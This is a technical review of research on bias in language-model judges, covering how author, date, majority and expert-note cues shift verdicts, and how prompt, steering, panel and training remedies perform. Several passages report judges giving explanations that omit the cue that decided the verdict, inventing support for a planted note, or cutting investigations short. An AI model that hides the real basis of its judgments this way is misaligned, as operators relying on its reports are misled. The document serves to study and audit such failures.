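Someone who reads only a judge's short explanation will rarely notice that an author or date label influenced the verdict. Longer records of the judge's reasoning reveal more, since they sometimes include a reference to the majority or expert it followed, or a finding that contradicts its verdict.

### How often judges mention a label

Marioriyad and colleagues measured the cue acknowledgment rate, the share of explanations that mention the cue as a reason for the verdict. Besides authorship labels, they tested date labels, which described an answer as written "recently (in 2025)" or "a long time ago (in 1950)". GPT-4o favoured the recent label by 30 points on factual questions. Yet the acknowledgment rate was zero for both judges and every label, across about 3,400 explanations in the published results (34 sets of 100 comparisons). The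 judges cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* repeated the measurement with six judges. For authorship labels, no judge's rate exceeded 2%. The rates for date and education labels varied much more:

| Judge | Date, factual questions | Date, stories | Education, factual questions | Education, stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
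| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 1% | 3.5% | 3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 7% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% | 0% | 58% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 5% | 76% | 13% |

A low rate of mentioning the label is only a problem if the label changed many verdicts, because a judge need not mention a label that didn't affect its verdict. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer has the recent label, even after the experimenter swaps the labels. Without labels it would have picked the same answer both times, so the label changed its verdict in one of the two runs. If the verdict shift rate is v, the label changed the verdict in at least v/2 of the runs, and an honest judge would mention the label in at least that many.

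The date label shifted Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories by 71 points, so at least 35% of its explanations should have mentioned the date, but none did. The education cue shifted Qwen's verdicts on stories by 74 points, so at least 37% of its explanations should have mentioned education, but only 13% did.

Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date in about half of their explanations on factual questions, but the recent label still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. On stories they almost never mentioned the date, and the shifts were nearly as large, at 31 and 29 points. An operator who checked these judges only on factual questions would be misled about how they explain verdicts on stories.

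Mentioning a cue in an explanation doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict. On factual questions, Gemma mentioned labels for the author's ethnicity in 25% of explanations and Qwen in 46%, but their verdict shift rates were 0 and −3 points, respectively.

The prompt may have kept the rates low. It asked for the number of the better answer first and "a brief explanation" second, so the judge wrote its explanation after choosing a verdict. For factual questions, the prompt also told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, which gave it little reason to mention the author or the date. Neither paper tested a longer explanation or one written before the verdict, and neither explains how the researchers counted mentions.

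### Why judges mention citations more openly

Ye and colleagues observed the opposite in CALM when they tested invented citations. The judges praised the references in their explanations, so a reader could see what had influenced the judgment.

One likely reason is that a reference is part of the answer. People commonly count good sourcing as a strength, so a judge can give it as a reason without appearing to break its instructions. An authorship label is outside the answer, so an explanation such as "I chose this because an expert wrote it" would show that the judge had used something other than the text.

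The date labels partly fit this explanation. Being up to date is a reasonable basis for preferring a factual answer but hardly for preferring a story, and Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date far more often on factual questions. But the explanation doesn't show why the other four judges never mentioned the date on those questions, or why Qwen often mentioned ethnicity but never gender.

An explanation that mentions a citation's influence is of limited use when the citation is invented. "Answer B cites a relevant book" sounds like a good reason, and the reader has to look up the book to discover the mistake. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, most of the recent judges marked answers down for their references. When a judge does this, an operator should also check whether the explanation describes the references as suspicious or gives another reason.

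### What reasoning traces show

A reasoning model writes a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, before it answers. Wang and colleagues examined traces from DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller R1-70b to see where a cue took effect.

The majority trace described earlier begins with an independent assessment. Once the judge considers that 90% of people prefer one answer, it changes its criteria, then applies the new ones as if they were its own.

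An endorsement had a similar effect on a question about the emancipation of the Russian serfs. DeepSeek-R1 first questioned the option that agriculture declined because serfs left farming, since most serfs had stayed in the countryside. After reading that a Harvard professor had chosen that option, it expressed hesitation about disagreeing and dropped its objection.

Both traces mention the cue openly, unlike the short explanations in the label experiments. But in the majority test the judge's reply was a single letter, so someone who saw only the reply would have learned nothing about the cue. The traces help only if the operator stores them and the model's provider makes them available in full.

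Wang and colleagues condensed these individual examples and annotated them with stages such as "social influence" and "criteria shift". The examples show that a trace can reveal a cue, but not how often it does. A judge could still follow the majority without mentioning it in the trace.

### How judges with tools go wrong

Brown and colleagues had more material to examine, because their judges left a record of every file they opened and every query they ran. The table gives the shares for the three causes of harmful flips described earlier:

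| Failure | Claude judges | All four judges, pass-or-fail verdicts only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides its own correct finding | 75% (Opus 4.7), 67% (Sonnet 4.6) | 46% |
| Invents support for the note | About 14% to 22% | 33% |
| Stops investigating early | 11% | 21% |

The range for invented support and the 21% are new calculations from the published shares. The Claude column also includes ratings of qualities such as completeness and robustness, for which no program could determine the right answer. Across all four judges and all kinds of rating, 23% of harmful flips came from stopping early, so the share for the two open models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, must be higher.

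*Overriding a correct finding* can be obvious to a reader or well hidden. In the database example, the judge wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." In another run, an agent answered questions about films and named a Wikipedia page in a footnote without giving its address. The judge accepted the footnote without the expert's note, but with the note it failed the work because the address was missing. Its stated reasons did not mention the expert, so a reader would see a strict but plausible verdict.

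*Inventing support* is easier to detect by checking the judge's claims against its record. One agent had to sort nine files into folders by size. The judge confirmed that all nine were in the right place, then claimed that the agent had worked in a backup folder and that the real test would check a different one. An earlier command run by the judge had shown that the backup folder was the one being evaluated. In a text-editing task, a judge lowered its completeness score from 100 to 88 because two short commands were not "meaningful", which the task did not require.

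*Stopping early* is the hardest to notice, because the evidence that matters is missing from the record. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but created its own table of 12 and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and gave the work a completeness score of 25. When given a note that the work was complete, it made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never counted those rows, and gave a score of 95. It noticed that the agent had created sample data but called this a minor concern. A reader might not realise that the judge had skipped a decisive check unless they compared the two runs.

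Brown and colleagues did not count how often the final explanations mentioned the expert, so their shares do not measure how often a judge that overrides its own finding discloses the cue.

### How reliable the classification is

Three models voted on the cause of each flip after reading the task, the note, the true outcome and the judge's records with and without the note. To test this method, three people labelled 97 flips of pass-or-fail verdicts without seeing the models' labels. All three people agreed on 76% of the flips, and at least two agreed on every one.

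The models' vote matched the human majority on 74% of the flips. The next table breaks this down, with counts reconstructed from the published percentages and errors.

| Failure, as labelled by people | Flips | Models agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides its own correct finding | 71 | 53 |
| Invents support for the note | 9 | 8 |
| Stops investigating early | 17 | 11 |

The paper reports that the models recognised 53 of 59 cases of overriding, but people put 73% of the 97 flips, or about 71, in that category. The figure of 59 probably excludes the 12 cases that the models mistook for invention.

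In total, the models labelled 26 flips as invention, while people found 9. The earlier table's 33% for invented support is therefore probably too high, and its 46% for overriding too low. The main conclusion about the Claude judges still holds, because the models tended to undercount overriding.

Voting made the classification slightly worse. Claude Opus 4.7 alone agreed with people on 77% of the flips, Llama 4 Maverick on 68%, and DeepSeek-R1 on 34%, about what guessing among three categories would achieve. An operator classifying a judge's errors this way should compare each model with human labels before including it in the vote. The paper doesn't break these agreement rates down by judge, so readers can't rule out that Opus classified its own failures more leniently.

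### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for a cue's influence without relying on what the judge writes. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. *Inside the Unfair Judge* recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, while it scored answers from 1 to 10 with and without a cue. For a prompt x at layer l, the effect of the cue is

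Δhₗ(x) = hₗ(x with cue) − hₗ(x without cue)

The typical difference over many prompts gives a direction vₗ for that kind of cue. The experimenters then added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was judging:

hₗ′ = hₗ + α vₗ

A positive α made the judge score clean answers as if they came with the cue, and a negative α returned its scores for answers with the cue to near their original level. A random direction of the same length had less than about a tenth of the effect, so the change did not come merely from disturbing the model.

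The directions for different biases were distinct but overlapped. Substituting one bias's direction for another's reduced the effect by a factor of 2 to 2.5, but the effect was still about 3 to 4.5 times that of a random direction. Removing one bias might therefore partly affect another. In the experiment, changing these directions was enough to change scores, though the judge might also respond to cues in other ways.

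A predictor that used the same directions helped to identify which scores a cue would lower. On three benchmarks that the researchers had not used to build it, the predictor reached an AUC of 0.82. AUC is the probability that a predictor gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen score that the cue lowers than to one that it doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. A language model that read only the text reached 0.63. The comparison somewhat favours the internal predictor, because the researchers had trained it, but not the text reader, on this judge.

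Some favourable cues lowered the judge's scores. A note such as "92% of reviewers found this helpful" reduced Llama's average score by 0.46 points (calculated here from results on nine benchmarks), and an unfavourable majority note reduced it by 1.56. An operator who looked only for inflated scores would miss the drop caused by the favourable note. In these tests the judge normally returned a score without written reasoning, so there was usually no explanation that could have revealed either effect.

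Mammen and colleagues tried to reduce deference to experts by a similar method. For each field, they collected correct answers in the styles of the highest and lowest of their four ranks, such as a professor and a high-school student in science. The answers did not mention who had written them. The direction is the average difference in activations between the two styles:

vₗ = average(highest-rank style) − average(lowest-rank style)

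The researchers then subtracted vₗ while the models answered medical questions on which a physician had endorsed a wrong answer. For all the models shown, accuracy moved back towards its level without an endorsement. Subtracting a direction derived purely from writing style reduced the influence of a professional title, which suggests that the models represent writing style and professional titles in related ways.

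This evidence is weaker than that from *Inside the Unfair Judge*. Mammen and colleagues report no comparison with a random direction, and they show the recovery only in a chart for wrong endorsements. The method might also remove the benefit of correct endorsements. Their models answered the questions themselves, so the effect on judging is untested.

Both methods require access to activations, so they don't work on judges available only through a company's online service. They are more practical for someone who runs an open model and wants to monitor it continuously.

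### Searching the prompt for cues

Ye and colleagues also tested a simpler approach in CALM, using a detection prompt. Before the judge gives its verdict, another language model, or the same one in a separate call, checks the judging prompt for known kinds of cue. This can find a label that the judge would never mention in its explanation.

Finding a cue doesn't show that it will change the verdict. In CALM's test, an invented citation had almost no measurable effect on GPT-4-Turbo, so a warning about that judge would often have been unnecessary. A detector without a search tool can't distinguish an invented reference from a real one, or a false expert note from an honest one. If it flags every reference, the operator may have to review most of the well-sourced answers.

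The best check depends on the cue:

| Cue | What the judge's text may reveal | What to look for in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citation | Open praise or criticism of the reference | References, followed by a search to verify them |
| Authorship or model name | Almost nothing in short explanations about authorship | Known names and words such as "expert" or "AI", including in file names |
| Majority statement | A mention of the majority in the reasoning trace | Percentages, vote counts and phrases such as "most people" |
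| Expert's verdict | Deference to the expert, or findings that contradict the verdict | Notes from reviewers or earlier judges |

An ordinary text search can find most model names and percentages with very little computation. A language model is more useful for reviewers' notes, whose wording varies. To learn whether a cue changes verdicts, the operator still has to remove it from a sample of prompts and run the judge again.

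## Which cues a prompt can neutralize, and what to do about the rest

An instruction in the prompt can weaken the effect of a false majority statement or a false expert note, but in experiments so far, no instruction has removed either effect for every judge. Instructions also help when a wrong answer contains invented references, though experiments have shown this only when the right answer had no references. The operator can usually delete author names, model names and vote counts, so these seldom need an instruction.

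### Warnings, self-reflection and worked examples

Wang and colleagues tried three additions to the system prompt. The *warning* names several biases and gives advice on each, such as "Don't let popular opinions sway your judgment" and "Fancy titles and citations can be misleading." The *self-reflection* prompt names no bias and only asks the judge to check its reasoning for bias and adjust it. The third addition is five *worked examples* about the cue in question. One asks for the formula of sulfuric acid, states that 90% of chemistry students chose a wrong option, and explains why this is irrelevant.

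The table shows the average accuracy of five judges on one preference dataset, Truthy-DPO, and on chemistry exam questions.

| Cue and task | No cue | Cue | Cue and warning | Cue and self-reflection | Cue and examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False majority, preference pairs | 64% | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
| False majority, chemistry | 50% | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| Invented reference, preference pairs | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
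| False endorsement, chemistry | 55% | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |

All three additions helped against majorities on preference pairs and against the professor's endorsement in chemistry. Majorities had not reduced average accuracy in chemistry, so there was no loss to recover, and the warning lowered accuracy by 2 points.

Wang and colleagues say they chose Truthy-DPO because it was the most vulnerable preference dataset, but in their results majority statements lowered accuracy less there than on the other three. The remedies might recover a smaller share of the loss on those three datasets, where the loss is larger.

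The averages also hide large differences between judges. This table gives each judge's accuracy on the preference pairs with a false majority statement:

| Judge | No cue | Cue | Cue and warning | Cue and self-reflection | Cue and examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 61% | 72% | 63% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 | 68% | 40% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 43% | 72% | 43% | 73% |
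| R1-70b | 62% | 42% | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 50% | 68% | 57% | 75% |

Self-reflection did not help DeepSeek-V3 but recovered most of R1-70b's loss. The endorsement results in chemistry vary even more. The professor's opinion cut DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 51% to 20%, and the warning raised it only to 24%. R1-70b reached 60% with self-reflection, higher than its 40% with no cue. Average accuracy with self-reflection equals the 55% average without a cue only because such differences cancel out.

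Llama 3.3's reported score with the worked examples looks like an error. It supposedly answered 81% of the chemistry questions correctly despite the majority statement, but it never exceeded 47% in the paper's four measurements without a cue. The examples lowered the other models' average from 52% to 47%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that self-reflection works better for reasoning models than for ordinary ones. In chemistry, though, both groups gained an average of about 8 points with the majority statement and 16 with the endorsement.

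### Repairing a verdict or reversing a bias

Wang and colleagues tested their remedies only on prompts with a cue. With the worked examples, the judges scored 74% and 78% on the preference pairs, well above the roughly 65% they had scored without a cue. If the examples had only neutralized the cue, the scores would have been near 65%.

The paper's test of answer order makes it less likely that the examples made the judges more accurate in general. The prompts in that test contained no false statement, and five similar examples lowered accuracy on the same dataset by 5 points.

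The judges may instead have learned to reject whatever the cue supported. In the printed majority and authority examples, the cue supports a wrong option, and the test prompts also always attached it to a wrong answer. With only two answers, a judge that rejects the supported one is always right. Rejecting one of ten options helps much less, which could explain why the examples were less effective in chemistry.

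An operator can find out by measuring accuracy with and without the cue, each time with and without the remedy. The amount repaired is

(N − C) − (N′ − C′)

where N is accuracy without the cue, C is accuracy with it, and N′ and C′ are the same figures with the remedy in place. For majority statements on the preference pairs, N − C was 64 − 47 = 17 points, and C′ was 74% with the examples. If N′ had been 80%, the cue would still have cost 6 points and the examples would have repaired 11. If N′ had been 91%, they would have repaired nothing. The operator should also attach the cue to the right answer in half of the pairs, so that a judge can't gain accuracy by opposing it.

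### Reminders tested in 2024

An older experiment avoids this problem. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) used the CoBBLEr majority test. The majority statement in this test supports each answer in turn, and a judge that ignores the statement scores 0.

| Added instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Be aware of this bias | 0.26 | 0.14 |
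| Give a reason for the choice | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Answer as most people would | 0.96 | 0.26 |

A single sentence naming the bias halved GPT-3.5's bias score and lowered GPT-4's by a third. Asking the judge what most people would choose nearly doubled GPT-3.5's score, which is understandable because the prompt also included the answer. An operator who asks a judge to predict users' preferences should therefore keep vote counts out of the prompt.

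The reminder slightly reduced the difference between answers with model names and anonymous answers for GPT-3.5, but not for GPT-4.

CALM's standard prompt told judges not to favour certain assistant names but did not mention majorities. That instruction may be one reason names had a smaller effect than majorities in that benchmark, though Ye and colleagues did not test the names without it.

### Having the judge review its own verdict

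Yin and colleagues compared a warning with a method they call *self-debiasing*, which takes three steps:

1. The judge chooses an answer without explaining its choice.
2. The same model receives the question, the answers, the verdict and a description of one bias. It reasons about whether that bias influenced the verdict and concludes with yes or no.
3. The judge reads the earlier verdict and this analysis, then makes a final choice.

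In the second step, they also tried a separate critic, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to detect biased verdicts. The table shows accuracy on 500 pairs per cue.

| Judge and cue | No remedy | Warning | Self-debiasing | Trained critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, references | 79% | 91% | 84% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-120b, references | 71% | 83% | 82% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 26B, references | 51% | 75% | 66% | 62% |
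| Claude Opus 4.6, majority | 95% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120b, majority | 88% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Gemma 4 26B, majority | 90% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

The warning worked best against references and needs only one call to the model. It corrected 62 of Claude's 106 wrong verdicts, while self-debiasing corrected 28. The warning also turned about 3 correct verdicts into wrong ones, judging by the overall accuracy, whereas self-debiasing turned none.

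One question shows why self-debiasing missed so many errors. The question is what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed, and the wrong answer is that the paper documented a link between vaccination and autism. The model's review identified the research as fraudulent but concluded that the judge had probably chosen this answer for its relevance, not its authority. The model therefore reported no bias, and the wrong verdict stood. The review prompt asks whether a bias influenced the judge, which is harder to establish than whether the answer is true, and it requires clear evidence before the model may conclude that one did.

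The operator doesn't need to know in advance which bias to look for. Claude's accuracy on references was 84% whether the review prompt described only the relevant bias or all seven biases in the study. It was 81% when the prompt mentioned only "any systematic bias".

These results have the same weakness as those of Wang and colleagues: the references were always in the wrong answer, and there was no run without them. Yin and colleagues also had a model make the correct answers sound casual or hesitant. The correct answer about Wakefield, for instance, ends with "not totally sure though." Their warning tells the judge not to penalize answers for sounding unsure, so some of its benefit may come from correcting for tone.

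Most of the judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested in 2026 already marked down good answers for containing references, so a warning against trusting references could increase that penalty. The safest part of Yin and colleagues' wording is the final line, an instruction to ignore the "presence or absence of references".

### Recording the evidence before ranking

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to stop labels from shaping the verdict by making the judge commit to its evidence first. Their method, Proof-Before-Preference, also has three steps:

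1. The judge writes notes on each answer's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes a passage to support each note. It may not give a score or a verdict yet.
2. The notes become final, and the judge uses only these notes to score each answer from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. The scores are added up to produce the ranking, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged pairs of document summaries. In most of the experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was better. Labels then attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional summarizing program.

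In one test, the judges gave a verdict under false labels, then saw the true labels and judged again. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with an ordinary prompt, but only 5% to 22% with Proof-Before-Preference. Listing the four criteria without fixing the notes in advance hardly helped, as the judges still changed 76% to 82%.

Ties explain part of the improvement. Without labels, judges using Proof-Before-Preference correctly called 82% to 94% of pairs a tie, while judges with the ordinary prompt almost never did. Ties can't explain all of it, because judges whose prompt only listed the criteria also called 71% to 84% of pairs a tie. Still, an operator whose judge has to name a winner should expect a smaller benefit.

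Tapwal and colleagues also measured the share of outcome changes that went towards the label. With true labels, the share was 1.00 for every judge using the ordinary prompt, and 0.00 to 0.77 with Proof-Before-Preference. However, a share of 1.00 could describe one changed verdict or hundreds. With the labels swapped, the share under the ordinary prompt was already close to zero, which is odd if the judges were simply following the labels. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the large drop in revised verdicts is the more convincing result.

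The published prompt still shows the judge the labels while it writes its notes, which may influence what it writes. Removing the labels, if the operator can, is simpler and safer than this procedure.

### What it costs to ignore true notes

The experiments of Tapwal and colleagues did not include expert verdicts, but Brown and colleagues tested a similar idea against their false expert note. They tried four defences with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

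- **Guard instruction:** one line in the system prompt says that earlier reviews may be unreliable or adversarial and that the judge should reach its own conclusion.
- **Evidence checklist:** the judge lists the task's requirements, cites something it has observed for each one, and passes the work only if every requirement has such support.
- **Learned guide:** a short set of rules, distilled from the judge's past runs, tells it to verify claims and stick to the literal requirements.
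- **Failure audit:** a second call without tools overturns any "fail" verdict that does not cite a specific observed failure.

Without a defence, the note flipped 18% of correct verdicts and 30% of wrong ones. The last column is a new calculation, explained below the table.

| Defence | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate | Worth adding if fewer contradicting notes are right than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
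| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% | 42% |
| Learned guide | 8% | 13% | 37% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 15% |
| Failure audit | 16% | 29% | 67% |

The guard instruction prevented the largest number of harmful flips and costs almost nothing to run, but it also prevented more than half of the corrections. The evidence checklist did little, even though it resembles Proof-Before-Preference. Its small effect fits the way Claude judges usually failed in these experiments. They established the right answer and then deferred to the expert, and a better record of the evidence does not prevent that deference.

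Whether a defence pays off depends on how often the notes are right when they contradict the judge. Call that share t. A defence that lowers the harmful flip rate by H and the helpful flip rate by G improves accuracy if

(1 − t) × H > t × G, or equivalently t < H / (H + G)

For the guard instruction, H is 13 points and G is 18, so the limit is 13/31 ≈ 42%. The limit of 67% for the failure audit is very uncertain because it is calculated from differences of 2 points and 1 point.

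Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time, the reviewer is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the reviewer is right in 0.25 × 0.85 ≈ 21% of cases, and only the judge is right in 0.75 × 0.15 ≈ 11%. The reviewer is then right in about 65% of their disagreements, so the guard instruction would lower accuracy. If the reviewer were right only 60% of the time overall, that share would fall to 33% and the instruction would help.

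Brown and colleagues wrote the guard instruction and the guide knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so they expect more general defences to do worse. They would prefer a judge that accepts a note only when its own investigation confirms it, but none of the four defences produced one.

### Removing labels and notes

An operator can avoid this trade-off by keeping the note out of the prompt and comparing it with the verdict afterwards, which uses the reviewer's knowledge without letting it influence the judge. In the example with a 75% judge and an 85% reviewer, the two agree on about 68% of pass-or-fail cases, and their shared verdict is right in 94% of those. A person can examine the remaining 32%.

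The operator can replace author and model names with "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" and store the key in a separate file. The names also need to be replaced in file names, spreadsheet columns and signatures. This does not stop a judge from favouring a familiar writing style.

When the labels have to stay, for instance because a tool inserts them automatically, the operator can run each comparison twice, swapping the labels the second time. If the two verdicts differ, either the label decided the outcome or the judge is inconsistent, and the operator can record a tie. In the expert-label test by Marioriyad and colleagues, at least 18 of the 100 pairs that GPT-4o judged would count as ties.

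In scoring, the operator can average the scores that an answer receives under each label. In the notation used earlier for file names, the average for document d under labels l and m is

q(d) + [a(l) + a(m)] / 2 + [b(d, l) + b(d, m)] / 2

The middle term is the same for every document, so it does not affect their ranking. The last term differs between documents and remains after averaging, so the method would work poorly for Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose reaction to a file name depended mostly on the document. Averaging also doubles the number of runs, or quadruples it if the operator swaps the order of the answers too.

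### Why references are hard to remove

Deleting a reference, unlike deleting a label, changes the text under evaluation. Sometimes the change is harmless. One wrong answer from Yin and colleagues says that "Sokolov et al." documented in a 2021 paper that phones die if charged past 100%. Without the reference, the claim about phones remains, and the judge can assess it on its own.

Removing the citation is harder in the Wakefield answer. The question asks about a particular paper, so the answer may not make sense without it. If the task requires sources, removing them also takes away something the judge was supposed to evaluate. Removal also hides a real fault if the reference was invented.

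One solution is to judge the content and the references separately. The operator removes the references from copies of both answers, wherever the meaning survives without them, and has the judge compare the copies. A separate check with a search tool establishes whether each source exists and supports the claim. The operator then decides how much the references should count, perhaps a lot for a medical report and nothing for a story. If a language model removes the references, someone should check a sample of its edits, because it may also change the claims or the tone. None of the experiments described here has tested this arrangement.

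### Panels of judges

Several judges can cancel out one another's random errors, but a cue in the shared prompt affects all of them. Suppose that each of three judges follows a false cue with probability p, independently of the others. The majority verdict follows it with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three judges vote and each independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 22% of the time, so the panel is slightly safer than a single judge. If each has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 65% of the time, and the panel is worse. Real judges often make mistakes on the same close pairs, which reduces the benefit of a panel in the first case.

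Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested panels whose members also read one another's opinions. In the debate version, a judge gives scores and reasons, a critic challenges them, and the judge can revise its verdict over three rounds. Every participant saw the majority statement. On the preference pairs from CALM, working alone, GPT-4o-mini kept 74% of its verdicts when it saw the statement. It kept 66% after one round of debate with another copy of itself and 70% after three. The figure fell in the first round for all nine combinations of judge and critic, on both datasets.

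The debate gave no protection, and Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. But they did not repeat the debates with an unchanged prompt, so some of the drop may be chance variation. In the same GPT-4o-mini debate, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answer order changed also fell, from 79% to 66%. A critic prompted to disagree could make verdicts less stable even without a majority statement.

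A *meta-judge*, which reads several judges' verdicts before writing its own, did about as well as a single judge. As meta-judges with four judges in the pool, GPT-4o-mini kept 75% of its verdicts, DeepSeek-V3 kept 69% (the same as alone), and Llama 3.3 kept 72% (compared with 77% alone). The pooled verdicts can themselves act as a majority statement. Having judges vote separately avoids this, but only removing the original cue prevents the error they share.

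### Training the judge

Further training can reduce a cue's effect even when it doesn't target that cue. In *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)*, Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models on about 140,000 examples of tasks such as comparing answers, explaining ratings and quoting evidence. On the CoBBLEr majority test, the judge trained from Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.10, down from 0.25 for the original model, and a smaller judge based on Mistral-Nemo scored 0.23, down from 0.54.

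For model names, the larger judge's score improved from 0.32 to 0.26, while the smaller one's worsened from 0.24 to 0.29. An operator who trains a judge therefore has to retest every cue afterwards.

Choosing a stronger judge worked just as well in this comparison. Without the extra training, Claude 3 Opus scored 0.08 and GPT-4 scored 0.10 on the majority test. These scores can be compared only within one paper, since Hsu and colleagues report 0.88 for GPT-3.5 while Sumita and colleagues report 0.52.

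The trained critic in the experiment by Yin and colleagues has a similar limitation, since its training covered majority statements but not invented references. It still improved accuracy on references, but less than a simple warning did, and it requires a second model.

### An audit, step by step

An operator can combine these remedies in the following order, starting with the cheapest and most reliable:

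1. Read a sample of complete prompts, including file names and notes, and list every cue they contain.
2. Delete names, vote counts and other information that the judge does not need. Keep reviewers' notes for comparison with the finished verdicts.
3. Measure the excess for each cue that remains, using pairs from actual use. Put references and other cues of uncertain direction on each answer in turn.
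4. Leave a cue alone if the whole interval for its excess lies below 0.05. If the interval includes 0.05, add more pairs.
5. For a larger effect, write a short instruction that names the cue. Test it with and without the cue, and include true cues as well as false ones.
6. If the instruction doesn't help enough, separate the cue from the judgment, try another judge, or send the affected cases to a person.
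7. Repeat the measurements after any change to the judge or the prompt.

Suppose an operator tests a judge of customer-support answers on 800 pairs. The judge repeats 94% of its verdicts when nothing changes, 82% when an answer gains an invented reference, and 92% when the answers carry model names. The excess, meaning the drop from 94%, is 12 percentage points for references, with an interval from about 9 to 15, and 2 points for names, with an interval from just below zero to 4.5.

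The result for names is below the threshold, so names need no special instruction or further testing. The operator deletes them anyway, because this takes one line of code and a small average effect can hide larger effects on individual answers.

References take more work to neutralize. The judge evidently penalizes them, since the better answer wins 70% of comparisons when neither answer has a reference, 60% when only the better one does, and 77% when only the worse one does. A test with real references gives almost the same figures. The operator tells the judge neither to reward nor to penalize references, because a separate check will cover them. Warning the judge not to trust them would be the wrong remedy.

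With this instruction, the excess falls to 0.07, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.10, and accuracy without references stays at 70%. The remaining effect may be too large, so the operator has the judge compare each pair that contains references a second time with the references removed. If 4,000 comparisons a month involve references, about 13% of them, or 520, will get two different verdicts, about 240 of them by chance alone. A person reviews those 520, and the search tool checks the references in the rest.
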